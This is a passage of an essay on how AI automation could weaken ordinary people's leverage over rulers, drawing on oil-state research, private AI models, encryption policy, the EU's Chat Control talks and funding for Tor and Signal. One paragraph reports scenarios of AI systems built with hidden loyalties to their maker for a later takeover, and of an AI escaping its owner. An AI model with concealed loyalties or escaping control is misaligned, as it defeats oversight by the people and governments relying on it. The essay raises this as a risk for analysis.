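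The farmer who produced 100 a year could leave for something worth 60 to her, so her ruler could take at most 40. Suppose a machine could now work her land and produce the same 100 at a cost of 20. If she leaves, the ruler loses her 40 and gains 80, so he is better off without her. He would have to take 80 from her to make her worth keeping, but that would leave her with only 20, so she would leave.

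She would have had little warning. Whether the machine cost 90 or 65, the ruler would have earned less from it than from her, and her tax would have stayed at 40. Her bargaining power would have disappeared when the cost fell below 60. People who judge their position by how the government treats them could therefore miss the change until it has happened.

This holds only if the farmer and the machine need the same field. If the ruler has plenty of spare land, he can put the machine there, and he still loses 40 a year by driving her away. But machine-grown grain might then bring the price down. If her harvest sold for 50 instead of 100, she would do better to leave even if he took nothing, so he would lose nothing when she left.

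Leaving may still protect people the ruler no longer needs, even if threatening to leave no longer gives them any leverage. They gain a better life elsewhere whether or not the ruler minds losing them. Parallel infrastructure would also still protect those who stay. If hospitals could run without nurses, Signal would still hide a nurses' meeting from the police, although a strike would no longer be worth planning. People could also still read banned books.

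A ruler who needs nobody might be less determined to keep people in. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing some three million people, many of them young and skilled. A government that didn't want their work would have had less reason to build the wall.

### Who owns the land, the power and the food?

Leaving was worth 60 to the farmer because someone elsewhere would pay 70 for her work and moving cost her 10. If the machines are there too, her work may be worth only 20, and leaving is worth 10. Automation can therefore make leaving less valuable to her as well as weaken her threat to leave. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could remove the incentive to invest in people, cites an argument that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, because AI systems don't have to eat.

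A farmer would be much safer if she owned her field. A plot on which a machine can earn 80 should rent for nearly that much, so an owner could live better than before without working, while a tenant would have to pay that rent. But the owner's income lasts only as long as the ruler respects her title. Police can seize a field, unlike a nurse's skill, and have a machine working it the next morning.

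Energy poses the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows fast. Suppose a household uses ten kilowatt-hours of electricity a day at 15 cents each. If a data centre can earn 60 cents from each kilowatt-hour, a supplier free to choose its customers will charge the household 60 cents too, raising its daily bill from $1.50 to $6.

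None of the alternatives in the earlier sections supplies food or power. Mutual aid comes closest, but it only moves income from people who still have some to people who have lost theirs. A hospital's sixty nurses can support a few sacked colleagues, but not if the hospital has replaced all of them. People in communist Poland had an advantage because private farmers kept about three quarters of the farmland, so families with relatives in the countryside could get food without relying on state shops.

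### What oil states suggest

Some governments already live mainly on income such as oil sales rather than on taxes, and political scientists call their countries rentier states. The comparison with AI is useful but covers only part of the argument.

| | Industrial state | Oil state | Largely automated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mostly taxes on people's work and spending | Oil sales | AI companies, through taxes or ownership |
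| Workers | Most adults | Few in the oil industry, many elsewhere | Some technicians |
| Soldiers and police | Many | Many, often well paid | Few |
| Dependence on foreigners | Trade | Oil buyers and equipment | Chips and perhaps models |

Researchers disagree about how much oil helps dictators. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that it makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had concluded the opposite from data going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself over time to avoid mistaking other lasting differences between countries for effects of oil.

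Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran that analysis and attributed most of the disagreement to the periods studied. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil states. Lall filled the gaps in the data by a different method and reached the same conclusion. Other researchers have found the post-1980 result fragile or attributed it to the particular history of the Middle East.

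If oil money frees rulers from their people, losing it should make them more dependent on their people again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil output per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because much of the world was also becoming more democratic, the gain relative to the trend among these countries is a better measure. It was about 9 points on a 100-point scale after fifteen years. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and pro-democracy protests increased. Andersen and colleagues can't rule out that some other event coincided with the peaks, but democracy scores had been level with the trend until then. Unlike oil income, which falls as fields run down, income from AI may keep growing, so rulers who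 lived on it might never face the same pressure.

Guyana's experience is a reason not to blame everything on oil. The country discovered huge offshore deposits in 2015, and in 2020 its government refused for five months to accept an election defeat. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) attribute the crisis to ethnic rivalry and a winner-take-all electoral system. A president had suspended parliament in 2014, before the discovery. But Guyana began producing oil only in late 2019, so it is too early to say how the revenue will affect its politics.

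Some rulers of oil-rich countries have treated their people well even though they didn't need their taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman.

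Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. When Marxist rebels sought to overthrow Oman's monarchy in the 1960s and 1970s, its rulers spent oil money on schools and clinics to win people over. In a worldwide comparison of oil states, those that faced an organised movement of this kind had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher, fifteen years later, than those that didn't. Separatist movements had no such effect, and Eibl and Hertog doubt that brief protests would either.

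The Omani rebellion is the most encouraging evidence for exit options in a state that doesn't need its people's work. The rebels had no taxes to withhold, but they could threaten the ruler's position, and their movement lasted long enough to be worth buying off. Parallel infrastructure can help such a movement last. But rulers in oil states fear rebels partly because their own soldiers might change sides. Oil never removed the need for soldiers, so we can't tell from oil states how a ruler with a loyal automated army would respond.

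It also matters where the replacement income comes from. *Position* proposes that governments tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A tax that slowed the replacement of workers would preserve some of their bargaining power. But if the state came to rely on the tax for revenue, it would be like an oil state, and citizens would depend on it to keep paying them.

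### Whom would the ruler still need?

AI cannot yet do most people's jobs, though it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, a score later agents have beaten. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never got any better, but AI has improved since then.

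The index covers only work that people can do at a computer, and people are still needed to change dressings, repair power lines and guard prisoners. Drago and Laine expect robots to take longer than office software, and they note that obstacles such as regulation, trade unions and cautious managers could slow the replacement of office workers too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats economic concentration severe enough to break democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for.

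Strikes could weaken long before software fully replaces workers, though, because a ruler only has to outlast them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 clerks in a tax office stop work. The remaining 200 can do only a fifth of the job, so the office is effectively closed. If software lets each of them do the work of three people, the office runs at 60 percent of its normal capacity, which is slow but bearable for months.

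The workers who remain essential gain power. Suppose a hundred farms like the original one now run on machines, which earn the ruler 8,000 a year and need ten mechanics. If the mechanics stop work, he loses up to 800 a year for each of them, twenty times what he lost when one farmer left. They might use this power to help the farmers, but nothing obliges them to, and the ruler can afford to pay ten people well and have them watched.

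Foreign suppliers have power over most rulers too. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A dictator will fall behind if these companies or their governments refuse to supply him. But the chips he already has will run for years, and the suppliers' demands may have nothing to do with his citizens. Companies that sell access to models can cut him off faster, but he can switch to models on his own machines, as Mali's authorities did.

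The ruler also has to trust the AI and whoever built it. In Hadshar's other scenario for 80,000 Hours, the head of an AI company hides loyalties to himself in systems that governments buy, and later uses them to take over. A ruler who replaces his generals with software may be exchanging one set of possible plotters for another. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that someone who seizes power with AI can't easily use people to keep the AI under control. In reply to *The Intelligence Curse*, another reader argues that an AI able to run a whole economy would already be too dangerous for anyone to control. Both objections are reasons for a ruler to hesitate, but they don't give the farmer anything to bargain with, because an AI that escaped its owner wouldn't need her either.

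### Could people have their own AI?

Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have AI that works for them, so that they stay economically useful. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also proposes making AI available to everyone as the remedy. An AI subscription wouldn't be much of an exit option, since the company can close the account or hand over its records. Open-weight models come closer, because their makers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download and then run offline.

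Such a file has some of the advantages of samizdat. People can copy it onto a small drive and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. Ana could ask it whether nurses may legally strike without a company or her phone provider seeing the question. It could also rewrite her leaflet to disguise her style, or explain what a new law had changed. Hadshar worries that people will lose track of what is happening as events speed up and powerful groups spread confusion, and a private model could help people keep track.

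The cost of running an AI model on a personal computer depends mostly on memory. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up about 336 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run only much smaller and weaker models. A desktop computer with enough memory for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $10,000 in 2025.

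Two hundred people could share that computer for $50 each, the amount Ana wanted to give the strikers. If it writes 15 words a second around the clock, each of them gets about 6,500 words a day. That is plenty for advice and translation, but not enough to do 200 people's jobs. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 330,000 such computers and does more work per watt. Hadshar expects the gap to widen, because rich people can buy more computing power and use it more efficiently.

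So a private model is more useful for living outside a regime than for putting pressure on its ruler. Even if the farmer had a machine as good as the ruler's, she would need a field to use it on, and he could still take the field. Her machine would make her more productive but no harder to replace. It would give her bargaining power only if it could do something his couldn't, or if enough people used such machines to organise against him.

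A government can also look for the hardware that runs large models. Few households need a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so police could ask shops who had bought one, or require owners to register such machines, as Romania did with typewriters. Small models on ordinary laptops would be much harder to control.

People who use open-weight models also depend on the companies that make them. The best of these models come from Chinese companies, which work under rules that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Outsiders can retrain a model to answer questions it avoids, but they have no reliable way to detect a hidden loyalty. The companies publish their models for commercial reasons and could stop, or governments could make them stop. People would still have the last version they had downloaded, but the ruler could buy or build better ones.

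## What harm do these alternatives allow, and who keeps them usable?

The encryption that hides Ana's strike meeting also hides the messages of people who abuse children, and a payment pool that conceals her gift to sacked nurses can also conceal a ransom. Any government, good or bad, has reason to want access to these messages and payments.

### What the police lose

American companies have to report any child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In 2024 the center received 20.5 million reports, containing about 63 million files. Meta began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023, and the center counted roughly seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, a drop it suggested was partly due to encryption.

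The case against encryption is strongest for child abuse, because scanning messages can find abusers whom nobody suspected. Police with a warrant can hack a phone only if they know whose phone to hack, and a child who lives with the abuser may have nobody who would report the abuse.

Money outside the banks causes other harms. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, of which $9.3 billion involved cryptocurrency. The US Treasury's financial crime unit counted $734 million in ransomware payments that year, down from $1.1 billion in 2023. The harm from cash is mostly tax evasion. The US tax authority estimates that people misreport 55 percent of income that nobody else reports to it, but only 1 percent of wages. Countries that protect cash by law accept some lost tax revenue.

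These figures count crimes in which the tools played a part, and many would happen without them. Fraudsters also use bank transfers and gift cards. Ransomware depends more on cryptocurrency, because gangs would struggle to collect millions from a foreign hospital any other way.

Official figures on terrorism are harder to find and less reliable. The FBI said in 2017 that it had failed to open 7,775 phones in a year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2024 that the service and the police had stopped 43 late-stage plots since March 2017, when WhatsApp was already encrypted. That shows police can work around encryption, but not how many plots they missed.

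### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument for surveillance in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but suppose anyone could build one at home from metal, glass and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 80.

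Surveillance would therefore have to be nearly complete. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI software scanned for suspicious behaviour and alerted officers. People could evade such a system by using an encrypted app or meeting in an unwatched room, so it would have to eliminate exit options.

Bostrom treated this as one reason to strengthen surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh, and he acknowledged that a despot could take over the system. The argument also depends on someone discovering a technology as dangerous as the home-made bomb, which nobody has done yet. Where a dangerous technology needs rare materials, governments can control those materials. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen customers' requests. But if a weapon needed only household goods and a recipe, most defenders of private messaging would probably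 have to reconsider their position.

### Hacking suspects instead

Defenders of encryption usually say police should hack particular suspects with a judge's permission. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users. Three years later Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests and about 900 million euros seized or frozen. Austria's parliament voted in July 2025 to let its intelligence service read suspects' encrypted messages, with judges approving each case.

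Hacking phones gives police a reason not to tell manufacturers about the flaws they rely on. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a Windows flaw that the NSA had known about and kept secret. Hacking also does not find abusers whom nobody suspects, though other methods find some of them. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but it sends the American centre more than a million reports a year, based on profile pictures and user complaints, among other things.

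The other common reply is that access built for a good government will end up with a bad one. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to the prime minister and about 100 other people. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into the networks of American phone companies, reportedly including systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use end-to-end encryption.

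An election can also change who has access. Schneier on Security argues that American agencies used to largely follow the laws limiting how they shared and combined databases, but no longer seem to under the second Trump administration. The people in those databases handed over their tax and medical records under the old practice and can't take them back.

The reply is weaker for systems that serve one country, since autocrats can build their own wiretaps even if they inherit none. It is strongest for global apps. If a British or EU law made Signal build a scanner, Ana's government could demand to use the same software.

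### Checking a message before it is encrypted

Client-side scanning tries to find illegal material without breaking encryption, by having the phone check a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it. For a photo that Ana sends to Ben, it could work like this:

1. A child-protection organisation turns each confirmed abuse image into a fingerprint, a string of digits that hardly changes if someone resizes the picture.
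2. The app maker puts a scrambled list of these fingerprints on every phone.
3. Ana's app calculates her photo's fingerprint before encrypting the photo.
4. If the fingerprint is close enough to one on the list, the app alerts the company.
5. An employee looks at the picture and, if it is illegal, reports it.

Apple announced a version of this in 2021 for photos stored on iCloud, its online storage service. It reported three false matches in a test on 100 million images, and planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches. If an app carried seven billion images a day, the same error rate would produce 210 false matches daily. Requiring 30 matches per account would remove nearly all of them, but would also miss anyone who sent only a few illegal pictures. After widespread criticism, Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

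Fingerprints can find only images that someone has already confirmed. To find new pictures, or adults who contact children to abuse them (grooming), software has to classify the content itself. If it wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, the same app would produce seven million false alarms a day. Checking them would take about 3,500 people, each reviewing 2,000 pictures a day. Police already receive many mistaken reports. Germany's federal police received about 205,700 reports through the American centre in 2024, and nearly half involved nothing criminal under German law.

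Determined offenders could avoid detection. Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London showed in 2022 that they could slightly alter more than 99.9 percent of images so that each looked the same to people but its fingerprint no longer matched the original's.

The software would work equally well with a different list of fingerprints. A government could add the fingerprint of a cartoon of the president or the cover of Ana's strike guide, and she couldn't tell, because the list on her phone is scrambled. Apple promised to refuse such requests and to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. But Apple has removed messaging apps from its Chinese store at the government's request, so its promise would be hardest to keep in the countries where it mattered most.

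The anoni.net community's article *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) ("Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations") reports both sides' views on scanning. A group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that client-side scanning is in effect bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images works and protects privacy. Both can be right, because matching reveals little about innocent pictures as long as the list contains only known abuse images.

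### Brussels and London in late 2026

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a law that opponents call Chat Control included scanning encrypted messages. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* ("EU Council apparently wants to use tricks to get more surveillance") that the European Parliament rejected that part, as did the member states after years of talks. Negotiators have provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted content, but the final text could change.

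They are still arguing about unencrypted messages, which companies may scan voluntarily under temporary rules. Those rules lapsed on 3 April 2026. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had warned that investigations would suffer (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*), so the lapse is a poor test of what police would lose without scanning. In July the EU restored the rules until 3 April 2028 and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE Project, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*).

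At least nine governments want the permanent law to let companies search for known abuse images, new ones and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular users, and to require a judge's approval. One Spanish argument for the wider version was that a group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, but companies can already scan public videos.

Ireland, which chairs the member states' side until the end of the year, hoped to finish at a meeting on 8 December. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The day after that account appeared, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse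 campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

Britain has pursued stored data instead. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the account even with a warrant. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read accounts, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American officials objected and that the British government later narrowed its demand to users in Britain.

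On 19 November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the order existed, which ministers had refused to do for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's argument that judges can already authorise searches of homes, parcels and cars, and that "the online world is no different." But unlike a search warrant, which affects one house, this order deprived every British user of a security feature. The judges have not yet considered whether the order is lawful and expect to do so in the first half of 2027. People outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

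### Why dissidents need ordinary users

Suppose Ana's city has 100,000 adults, 100 of whom organise strikes. All 100 use a specialist messaging app, along with 20 people who like new software. If the police get a list of the app's users, five in six people on it will be organisers. Officers who make ten visits a day can visit everyone on the list in 12 days.

If the organisers use an app that 60,000 people in the city have, only one user in 600 is an organiser, and visiting every user would take more than 16 years. The specialist app may have better encryption, but it hides each user among only 120 people. Even 1,000 more ordinary users there would cut the organisers' share from 83 to 9 percent.

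Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed Tor's basic method in the 1990s. Tor became public partly because anyone who saw a connection coming from the network would have known it was the navy's if only the navy had used it.

As with Bluetooth mesh apps, few people install security software before they need it, so an app's default settings matter more than its options. Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in "secret chats", which people have to start deliberately, and doing so suggests that they have something to hide. WhatsApp finished switching on Signal's protocol for about a billion people in April 2016 without their having to do anything. The protocol has probably protected more people in WhatsApp than in Signal's own app. Blocking a popular app is also politically harder, because a ban angers people who use it only for ordinary things such as sending family photos.

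An app's ordinary users give cover to abusers as well as organisers, and neither app makers nor governments can let one group hide without the other. Criminals lose that cover on a service with few ordinary users. British police said that EncroChat's sole use was to plan crimes, which made it much easier to justify attacking every phone on the service.

### Who pays

Ordinary users can hide dissidents only if somebody keeps the software working.

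| Tool | Who runs it | Main sources of money | If the main source stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | An American nonprofit and thousands of volunteers with relays | Governments, companies, foundations, donors | Relays keep running, but repairs slow down |
| Signal | An American nonprofit | A WhatsApp founder's money, then donations | The service stops when it can't pay for servers |
| WhatsApp | Meta | Meta's advertising and business customers | Meta decides |
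| Psiphon, Lantern and similar tools | Small companies and nonprofits | Grants, advertising, paid plans | Free users lose access first |

In the year to June 2024, Tor's income was about $7.3 million, according to the Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials*. The American government supplied 35 percent, down from 53.5 percent two years earlier, and most of the government's share came from the State Department. Sweden's aid agency gave almost 8 percent. Volunteers contributed an estimated 7,614 hours of programming, and the accounts leave out the cost of the relays that volunteers run.

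Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, started Signal's foundation in 2018 with $50 million. In 2023, Signal expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. At the time, it was spending about $6 million a year on the text messages that verify new users' phone numbers.

The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit financed by the US Congress, was an early backer of Signal and Tor and became the world's largest funder of tools for reaching the open web, according to the Benton Institute's *President Trump ends program millions in China use for internet, worrying Congress*. On 15 March 2025, the agency that passes on its money ended its grant. The agency reversed the termination within weeks, after the fund sued, as The Diplomat (2025) reported, but then held back much of the money. The fund told the court it could no longer make emergency grants to people under digital attack.

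In November 2025 a judge ordered the US media agency to pay the Open Technology Fund nearly $20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency’s Payments* (2025). In March 2026 the same judge ruled that ending the fund's grant had been unlawful and that the fund must receive $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). Congress had required this spending by law, which gave the fund grounds to sue. Many other groups lost their funding in the wider foreign aid cuts, which also ended support for experts who build anticensorship and encrypted communication tools, according to Freedom House.

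Relying on one government for funding also affects whom the tools serve. Tor's American grants in 2023–24 included projects for China, Hong Kong, Tibet and Turkmenistan, but none for a country allied with the United States. People in an autocracy allied with the United States can still use the software, but there may be no money to fix it when their government finds a new way to block it. American funding also lets rulers call the tools foreign weapons, as Poland's government did with the underground press.

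Private support can disappear just as quickly. In 2018, Google and Amazon stopped letting Signal hide its traffic behind their servers. Signal still rents computers from large American cloud companies, and it went down for many users when part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025.

Small donors are harder to pressure. Tor recently raised more than $200,000 from them, according to TechRadar's *Tor Project proved a crowd of small givers can bankroll internet freedom*, but that is about a twelfth of what the American government gave it in 2023–24. Volunteers can run relays, as helpers in Iran ran proxies for their relatives. Signal depends on central servers, so its users can't keep it running themselves if the money runs out.
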